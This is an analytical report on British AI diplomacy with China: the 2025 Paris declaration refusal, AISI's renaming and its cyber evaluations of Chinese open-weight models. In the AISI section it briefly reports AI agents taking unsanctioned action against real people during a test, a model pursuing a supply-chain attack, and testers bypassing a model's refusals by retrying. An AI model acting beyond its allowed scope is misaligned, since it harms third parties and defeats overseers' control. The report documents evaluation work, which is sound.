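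Kyle wanted to reduce dependence by building more in Britain. He called DeepSeek's work "fantastic" and said that Britain had the same ingredients, adding "we should be doing it, and we will". But Britain already depended on American companies. When peers asked him in November about the dominance of a few technology suppliers, he had defended the security of Amazon, Microsoft and Google by pointing out that the CIA and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, bought services from them. Ministers could not offer the same reassurance about DeepSeek. Labour still saw benefits in open-weight models as well as risks. In December 2025 the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, answering a question about Chinese models in *Artificial Intelligence: China*, wrote that releasing models openly "decentralises control" and lets more developers innovate.

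In these first reactions, ministers talked much less about the dangerous abilities discussed at Bletchley than about data and censorship. Singer had used o1 as his example of such abilities in October. OpenAI had rated o1's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. R1's similar overall performance does not show that it was equally capable in biology, but nobody in the British government had been able to check before its release. Kyle's law would not obviously have helped, because Britain had little power over a Hangzhou company that let anyone download its model from the internet. AISI would have needed help from DeepSeek or Beijing to see such a model in advance. Reeves had agreed a channel for talking to Beijing about AI nine days before R1 came out, but officials did not hold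 their dialogue until May.

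## The refusal to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It was the third summit in the series that Britain had started at Bletchley. China signed the Paris declaration, formally the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but Britain and the United States did not.

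### From safety to action

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted the summit to focus more on opportunity than on risk. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, and the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and poorer countries' access to AI. At the summit, France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

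China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who was much more senior than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that Starmer chose not to attend and Kyle represented Britain.

The organisers gave safety little space in the programme. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the programme had sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, while banners promised "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes participants hurriedly arranging their own sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city.

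### What the signatories agreed

The declaration set six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025): wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. The practical measures were modest. Nine governments founded a platform to share data and tools for public-interest AI, but Britain and China were not among them. Signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

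The declaration addressed safety in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they named in that paragraph was AI's risk to "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content. Many of the same governments had accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but in Paris they did not mention frontier AI, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on when a model's risks become severe ready for the French summit, but the declaration contains none.

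The signatories listed governance work under way at the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and several other bodies. They reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, and promised to avoid duplication without saying which body should do what. Britain had its own reason to want those roles clarified, because a UN panel might repeat the work of the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat AISI hosted. No minister publicly objected on these grounds.

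Much of the text suited Beijing, whose Global AI Governance Initiative had also called for wider access to AI, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN. The signatories also listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones. China presumably found the wording on human rights harder to accept, since the signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based" and called for respect for human rights law. China's signature makes it less likely that similar wording kept it from signing in Seoul, and more likely that the obstacle was the plan for testing models, which has no equivalent in the Paris text.

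### Counting the signatories

Published totals range from 58 to 61 countries. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the first version from the French president's office, has 73 numbered signatories. These include organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po, and Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57 countries. The Canadian copy lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex that evening, gave the same total.

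Fifty-eight countries signed at the summit, and the higher figures probably include later signatures. The Élysée said that day that more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and two days later Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 61.

All eight countries that had joined Britain and the United States in the Bletchley testing agreement, including France, Germany and Japan, signed the Paris declaration. By refusing to sign, Britain took a different position from most of the like-minded countries it had worked with on AI, as well as from China.

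### Britain's reasons

American objections to the draft became public before the summit ended. Kyle then told Politico on the Monday that Britain "was in negotiations", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. At lunchtime on Tuesday, Starmer's spokesman would not comment on "live" discussions, but said the government would only sign initiatives in the national interest.

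Later that afternoon No 10 gave the explanation that ministers have used since. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a spokesman who said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". He added that it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". Clark, the AI minister, was vaguer, telling MLex that "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with".

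Parliament tried several times to find out which areas. On 26 February a peer asked whether the government would suggest amendments, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the two reasons. On 7 March Clark wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, which shows that British officials had tried to change the draft before rejecting it. In a debate on 29 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details".

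On 7 July a Conservative peer, the Earl of Effingham, asked why Britain had refused to sign when China, India, Japan and others had. Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, promised him a written reply. In her letter of 24 July, Twycross (2025) said that Britain "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration" and repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She added that any British law on AI would have to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". As far as the public record shows, the government had not by then identified a sentence it wanted to remove from the declaration or add to it.

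### What Britain did sign in Paris

Although the UK government refused to sign the declaration, it signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and on cybersecurity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* attributes this to a government spokesperson, and Twycross confirmed it in July. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* also reported on the day of the refusal that Britain was joining other initiatives.

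Neither the spokesperson nor Twycross named the agreements. The one on sustainability may have been the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched at the summit with two UN agencies. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that the coalition has 91 partners, including ten countries.

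Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability, so it probably did not reject the declaration over the word "sustainable", which was one of the words American officials reportedly disliked. It also signed an agreement on cybersecurity, which fits its complaint that the main text neglected security.

### Reactions in Britain

The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected at once. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility as a world leader" in safe and ethical AI. Dudfield was mainly concerned about misinformation, the one risk on which the signatories had promised further work. The declaration offered much less to someone worried about biological weapons or loss of control.

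The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, criticised both the government and the declaration. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Its director, Gaia Marcus, complained in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the declaration "fails to build on the mission of making AI safe and trustworthy" and offered no means of holding companies to account. The two criticisms are compatible, because most of what the signatories agreed was hard to dispute and Britain's stated complaint was about what they had left out.

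Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, thought people were paying too much attention to the signatures. He told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and funding announced in Paris mattered far more than the communique.

Campos and Touzet were more favourable to the government, writing that the refusal, together with continued spending on AISI and on ARIA, a government research funding agency, "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". They hoped Britain and the EU might form a group focused on managing AI risks, and suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest.

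Their interpretation fits the stated reasons and the neglect of safety in Paris. But Australia, which had also signed at Bletchley, signed the Paris text, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* described it as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Britain also did not publish an alternative text with the missing material on security, which would have been the clearest way to defend what it had started. Days later it removed "safety" from AISI's name.

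### The New Delhi declaration, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, and this time Britain endorsed the declaration. ThePrint (2026) lists Britain, the United States, China and Russia among the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, adopted on 21 February 2026. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026), which summarises the official statement, also names Britain.

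Counts again differ slightly. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations, which matches the 88 that most outlets reported. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later.

The New Delhi declaration has much in common with the Paris declaration that Britain had rejected. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes seven pillars, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and "secure and trusted systems". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration is non-binding, and the Daily Sabah found only voluntary initiatives in it, with no concrete commitments. The signatories called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust", and the Paris signatories had also wanted AI to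 be secure and trustworthy.

Britain's endorsement shows that ministers would accept a broad, non-binding declaration on AI alongside China. That makes the reasons they gave in 2025 harder to accept as a complete explanation, though those reasons may still have been true. The government may have obtained wording it preferred, or decided that a second refusal would be too damaging.

### Why Britain refused

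The UK's stated reasons for not signing are well supported as criticism of the text. The declaration puts no body in charge of any work on frontier AI and contains almost nothing on national security. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, but this does not excuse the gap. According to the same footnote, previous summits took that approach too, and governments still discussed cyber and biological risks at Bletchley. People with no obvious wish to please Washington also found the declaration weak. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

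The stated reasons do not explain why Britain felt it had to refuse. Signing a vague, non-binding text usually has few consequences, and eight of Britain's closest partners on AI testing signed this one. If ministers thought the Paris text too vague about governance, they should have had similar doubts about the New Delhi text.

The explanation that Britain was **following Washington** has considerable circumstantial support but no direct evidence. The American objections were public while Britain was still negotiating, and the two countries refused to sign on the same day. In *Expert Comment*, a discussion of the summit by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas thought Britain's decision appeared to reflect alignment with the United States and a lighter approach to regulation. Britain also had reason to be careful that week because President Trump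 was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium. The BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate, as it was trying to stay on good terms with Washington while moving closer to the EU.

Britain and the United States have also made the same choice at every summit in the series:

| Summit | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
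| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

This is suggestive, but four cases are few, and only in Paris did the two countries stand apart from most of the others.

No 10 denied the connection. "This isn't about the US," its spokesman said. "This is about our own national interest." The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* reports that the communities minister, Alex Norris, replied "that's not how we make decisions" when asked on Sky News the next day whether Britain had sided with the new administration. These denials are weak evidence, because ministers would have said the same thing whether or not they were following Washington.

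The better evidence for No 10's account is that the two governments wanted different things. CSIS concluded that they refused "for very different reasons". The United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and Vice-President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the declaration contained too little about security. The American decision could still have influenced the British one, because a declaration that the leading AI power had rejected was less useful to Britain, and refusing to sign was less conspicuous once the United States had also refused. Most likely Britain disliked the text but would have reluctantly signed it if the United States had.

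**Protecting AI investment** is a plausible part of the background but a weak separate explanation. The government had been postponing its AI bill, and City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that ministers were wary of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* discussed the refusal alongside that delay, and noted that many people saw it as an about-turn for a party that had planned to regulate AI. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly she could not tell whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

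UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that environmental responsibility had to be balanced against the industry's growing energy needs, and that he hoped the refusal would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. But Britain had just signed a separate agreement on sustainability, so it probably did not share all of UKAI's concerns.

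The declaration gave investors little to fear. It put no duties on companies, and the signatories promised to make innovation "thrive". Macron signed it at the same summit where he announced €109 billion of investment. If ministers were thinking about money, they were more likely worried about how the Trump administration would react to a British signature than about the text, which would make this explanation hard to separate from the view that Britain was following Washington.

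**Reluctance to join a text backed by China** is the explanation with the least support. No British official publicly tied the refusal to China's signature. The suggestion comes mostly from the context, since Vance told the summit that partnering with "authoritarian regimes" is never worthwhile, and gave cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, reported that China's signature surprised some observers. One of its subheadings raises the possibility that Britain too was giving a veiled warning about China. But the only British statement that follows is the one about practical clarity and the challenge AI poses to national security, which did not mention any country.

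British policy at the time is also evidence against the idea that Britain refused because China signed. A month earlier Reeves had agreed the AI channel with Beijing and welcomed the Shanghai conference that the Paris signatories would list as a milestone. Britain's security partners also signed alongside China. They included Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, and Japan, which had opposed inviting China to Bletchley. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia.

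## The AI Security Institute, its new name and what it shares, from February 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The institute kept the initials AISI, and Kyle said its work would stay the same.

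### What Kyle announced in Munich

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice had led to the Huawei ban.

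Ministers also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with those subjects.

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the announcement, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described a significant change in Britain's approach. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, and warned that the models' weaknesses could endanger national security.

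AISI did not drop "safety" in the sense of keeping AI systems under human control. In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that models could become dangerous even if no criminal or hostile state misused them. That spring AISI published a test of whether models can copy themselves without help, and in July it launched a fund for alignment research. Hogarth's account fits this record better than Meyer's headline.

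### Whether the new name affected work with China

Kyle made two statements on 24 February that together describe Britain's position on China quite well, though neither mentions it. In the letter to Onwurah, he said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier, so the instruction plainly covered Chinese models. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said AISI's research would be "shared with our allies", but he did not promise to share the findings with China.

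Britain had already agreed at Bletchley on joint testing that excluded China, and had helped set up a network of institutes without it, so the new name didn't end any joint work with Chinese testers. The technology department still sent officials to Beijing for a dialogue on AI three months after the name change.

The defence ties may have made cooperation with China slightly harder. For example, a security official would have more reason to refuse a visit by Chinese researchers if AISI's staff also worked with a military laboratory. But it is unclear how new those ties were, because the announcement presented the defence partnership as part of the change, while Kyle's letter described it as work that would continue.

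"Security" is also harder than "safety" for the UK and China to share as a goal. Chinese leaders had endorsed AI safety in their own speeches, but Kyle said that the renamed AISI would protect Britain and its allies from people who would use AI against their "democratic values, and way of life". Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that he meant them.

### What AISI gives to everyone

AISI publishes a good deal of its work for anyone to use. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A tester writes a set of tasks, and Inspect gives them to a model, which can use tools and hold a long exchange. A second model can mark the results. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists dozens of ready-made evaluations, a library for experiments on controlling AI agents, and a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments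 used for testing.

A developer in Hangzhou can download Inspect as easily as one in London, but how many Chinese developers do so is not publicly known. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes a convergence in methods at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but this does not show that the laboratory uses Inspect.

AISI has also been open about its own failures. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The following month it posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Chinese officials can read all of this, so Britain does not need a special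 channel to tell Beijing about incidents it is willing to describe publicly, although a channel would be quicker and could carry details that AISI would not post online.

### What AISI gives to allies

AISI shares more with allied governments. It has announced agreements or joint statements with the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Australia. The American agreement, from April 2024, provides for joint testing, shared access to models and staff exchanges. AISI has not announced a partnership with any Chinese body.

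The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the terms of one such agreement, which the UK and Canada first announced in May 2024 and renewed on 13 October 2026. The two governments will develop compatible standards for AI security, so that each country can recognise practices the other has approved. They will share more information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Their institutes will regularly exchange findings on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. The institutes will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, so these may never happen.

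Japan and France belong to the international network of institutes, which Britain coordinates, but not to the Five Eyes, so under the Five Eyes clause Canada can receive reports that they cannot. Britain cooperates much less with China, through only the loosely defined channel that Reeves agreed in January 2025.

### What AISI keeps to itself

AISI shares other results only with the model's developer or keeps them inside government. It tests some frontier models before release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The developer needs the details to fix the vulnerabilities, but an attacker could use the same details until they are fixed.

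AISI also has to keep the companies' trust. Kyle's planned law would have made testing before release compulsory, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI still had no legal power to demand a model and relied on the companies' goodwill.

Goodwill does not explain every case of secrecy. Nobody's permission is needed to test an open-weight model, yet AISI measured how far such models trailed the frontier through most of 2025 and did not publish its estimate until July 2026, in AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

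### AISI's tests of Chinese models

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they build more powerful agents. Its contact with each is very different, since American companies give AISI some of their models before release, whereas AISI's published tests of Chinese models all came after release.

The July 2026 study compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest would suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of cyber security, and the eight hardest would usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five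 months before it.

Short tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treated the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer ranges than tasks.

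The models' safeguards barely slowed the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. A full run on the range cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), issued a joint assessment. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

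The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the leading American models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which may explain part of the difference, although Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

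By December the most capable Chinese open-weight model had caught up with where the American frontier had been in June. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest. The gap in months was about the same as in July, but both Chinese and American models had improved, and anyone could now download a model that could do what only closed models had done six months before.

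Britain can therefore learn a lot about Chinese models without Beijing's help, but not in time for the developer to fix a flaw before release. The published results cover only cyberattacks, and AISI warns against using them to judge other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy any tighter American restrictions on Chinese models. A ban would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the leading American labs' fees, and Chatham House cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It thinks AISI's technical credibility gives Britain a better way to influence how governments manage frontier AI. AISI would probably have more credibility in Beijing if it published more of its tests of Chinese models on its own, since an assessment issued jointly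 with Washington is easy to dismiss as American policy.

### Whether Chinese researchers can get British money

AISI's funding rules are much more open to China than its testing agreements are. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched with other funders in July 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide" could apply, according to AISI's *How to apply*.

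The fund's detailed rules do not exclude China. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AI Security Institute) defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency, and Tsinghua University would qualify. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025), officials confirmed that the fund had no nationality restriction. Chinese researchers would keep the rights to anything they discovered, but the project would have a worldwide licence to use it.

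Any obstacle to funding work at a Chinese university lay in the checks on applicants. Officials verified each applicant's legal registration and finances and could make further inquiries. They listed financial instability, fraud risk and ineligibility as grounds for rejection, but did not list links to a foreign state. AISI and its partners could also remove an applicant whose information did not satisfy them, and each funder could apply its own criteria. The partners included Anthropic, Amazon and the Canadian institute, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Any of them might have been reluctant to fund a Chinese university.

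The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that 60 projects had won funding, out of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The announcement does not list the countries, and the three projects it describes are all North American. The rules allowed Chinese institutions to compete, but do not show whether any did.

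A smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, was also open to researchers worldwide. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of up to £200,000 for work on subjects including cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, which are more sensitive than the subjects of most alignment research.

Conditions for such grants have since worsened. On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued an alert about a Chinese institute that it said was funding research on AI and other subjects for China's state security service. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The alert was about Chinese money going to British researchers, not the reverse, but officials checking a Chinese applicant would surely have it in mind. By then the Alignment Project had closed to applications, and the AI Security Institute's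 *The Alignment Project* says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

### Which safety work rivals can share

Britain has not published a test for deciding what AISI may share with China. Bucknall and colleagues propose one that rates four areas of technical work against the four dangers they see in working with a rival.

| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
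|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank best because experts who write a shared standard mostly record what everyone already knows. Examples of such standards include a common definition of an AI incident and guidance on what a company should do when a model crosses a risk threshold. The danger is political, since states and companies have sometimes used standards bodies to favour their own industries.

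Verification is almost as suitable for cooperation between rivals, because checking a developer's claim does not improve its model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival that helped to design the checking tools could hide a flaw that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters and software, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Sharing evaluation methods is a risk because testers have to find ways to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares a technique like that with a rival gives the rival a way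 to improve its models. Tests for weapons or cyber abilities also contain sensitive expert knowledge.

These ratings are the judgements of about twenty researchers and do not weigh risks against benefits. None is higher than moderate. The researchers were thinking mainly of the United States and China. Britain has fewer frontier models of its own to protect, but it holds other countries' secrets and could lose the access AISI depends on if they leaked.

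Bucknall and colleagues single out tests for false or biased content as a type of evaluation that rivals could work on together without revealing anything sensitive. Bias is one of the two subjects that Kyle said AISI would not focus on. The February 2025 change therefore slightly narrowed the scope for work with China, though agreeing with Beijing on what counts as bias would have been difficult anyway.

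Inspect does well on all four criteria. Developers could use it to test and improve their models, but they have plenty of other software for that. It gives China no special advantage because anyone can use it. The framework contains no secrets, since the sensitive part of a weapons test is the questions, which AISI can keep private. The main danger would be sabotage if outsiders contributed to the code, but that would be harder to hide because anyone can inspect it.

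"The Last Ones" is a more difficult case. AISI has published the length of the attack, the size of the network and the models' scores, from which a rival could learn little beyond how its own model compares. With a working copy of the range, Chinese developers could train a model to attack networks better by running it against the range thousands of times, and they could see how British experts put an attack together. AISI made up the network, so the range would not reveal anything about a real British one and is less sensitive than a test modelled on actual infrastructure. AISI would still be right to share the scores and withhold the range.

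In both cases the criteria support what AISI already does, but they don't support leaving China out of work on standards. Standards are the first item in the partnership with Canada, and Bucknall and colleagues rate them the safest area. Britain may prefer to settle its position with allies before facing Chinese negotiators, as Japan wanted to do in 2023, but that only justifies delaying talks with China about standards.

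### Whether safety research also speeds up capability

Someone who accepts these distinctions may still object that alignment research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes AI more useful. On this view, when AISI funds alignment research and makes the results public, it helps Chinese developers compete and perhaps helps the Chinese armed forces.

Bengio and colleagues reply that some safety advances, such as certain verification methods, risk management standards and some risk evaluations, offer "minimal competitive edge" while serving everyone. They compare AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information. They cite Bucknall and colleagues on the point, and Bengio is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support for the ratings above.

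The comparison with aviation works well for incidents. An airline that learns why a rival's aircraft crashed does not learn how to build a faster one, and a Chinese laboratory that learned why an agent escaped from a British test would mostly learn to be more careful. The comparison works less well for alignment, where safety and usefulness are harder to separate. Bucknall and colleagues add that if a project would advance dangerous abilities far enough, that may be a reason not to do it at all, even without a partner. For much alignment research, the practical choice is whether to publish, because Chinese developers can read a published paper even if their government has no agreement with Britain.

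The objection clearly applies to some of AISI's published work. With Irregular, a security company, AISI found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Evaluators who don't know this will underestimate what a model can do. Attackers can also use the finding, though a well-funded one would probably have discovered it without AISI's help.

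## The China audit and ministerial visits to Beijing, March 2025 to summer 2026

Labour finished its audit of relations with China in June 2025. In January 2026, Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit China in eight years. AI was a small part of both. The two governments came closest to a public promise on AI safety at the officials' dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, but only in vague terms. None of the ten agreements Britain listed after Starmer's visit was about AI.

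### The officials' dialogue

China wanted more contact on AI than Britain was offering. Xing (2025) reported in *Ambassador urges UK to work with China on science, technology* that on 14 May 2025 China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, urged the two countries to continue their exchanges on AI without "overstretching the concept of national security". Speaking to entrepreneurs, he presented AI mostly as an industry, but he also mentioned that China had sent a delegation to Bletchley.

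The dialogue took place six days later. Chris Jones, a Foreign Office director responsible for technology, co-chaired it with the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Cabinet Office also took part. The Chinese side included the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots. The participants were well placed to discuss an AI accident because they included diplomats used to talking about weapons and officials who deal with AI companies.

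Sun (2025), writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported that the two sides promised practical cooperation for the "healthy and safe development" of AI.

### What the audit said about AI

Lammy presented the audit to the Commons in a speech on 24 June and did not publish a separate document. He explained in the speech, the UK government's *China audit*, that officials had done much of the work at a high level of classification and that he could not disclose most of the detail "without damaging our national interests". He gave MPs a broad summary instead.

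On security, Lammy described threats ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to the repression of Hong Kongers in Britain, and announced £600 million for the intelligence services. He also promised to consult on the 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, in which investors must notify the government of certain deals so that ministers can block any that threaten national security. On the economy, he said China was Britain's third-largest trading partner and 11% of British research output had Chinese co-authors. He thought too few British diplomats spoke Mandarin.

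Lammy mentioned AI once, with electric cars and space travel, as a field in which China had "pursued relentless innovation". He said Britain must develop new dialogues with China on climate, development, global health, science and trade. He did not include AI, although British officials had discussed it in Beijing five weeks earlier.

The Liberal Democrat spokesman, Calum Miller, called the failure to publish a document "immensely disappointing", according to Parallel Parliament's *China Audit* (2025). Lammy told MPs that the Intelligence and Security Committee could examine some of the classified detail. The government later maintained, in a reply to a parliamentary committee, that he had "fulfilled his commitment to update the House". That was true, but the update left outsiders little to examine. Matthews (2025) argued in *Is China friend or foe to the UK?* that Britain needed a better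 plan for a world of Chinese dominance and that the public should be able to scrutinise it. Germany had published a full strategy on China in 2023.

The government can easily justify keeping secret the parts of the audit about spies and weak points in infrastructure, but it has less reason to withhold whether Britain wanted to work with China on AI safety. Disclosing that would not have helped an adversary, and Britain would have had to tell Beijing anyway before any cooperation could begin.

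The government published its *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) on the same day. The strategy said the audit had shown the need for "direct and high-level engagement" with China, partly to reduce "the risks of misunderstanding and poor communication". It named climate change, global health and financial stability as problems on which China mattered. As in 2023, the government did not extend the argument about misunderstanding to AI.

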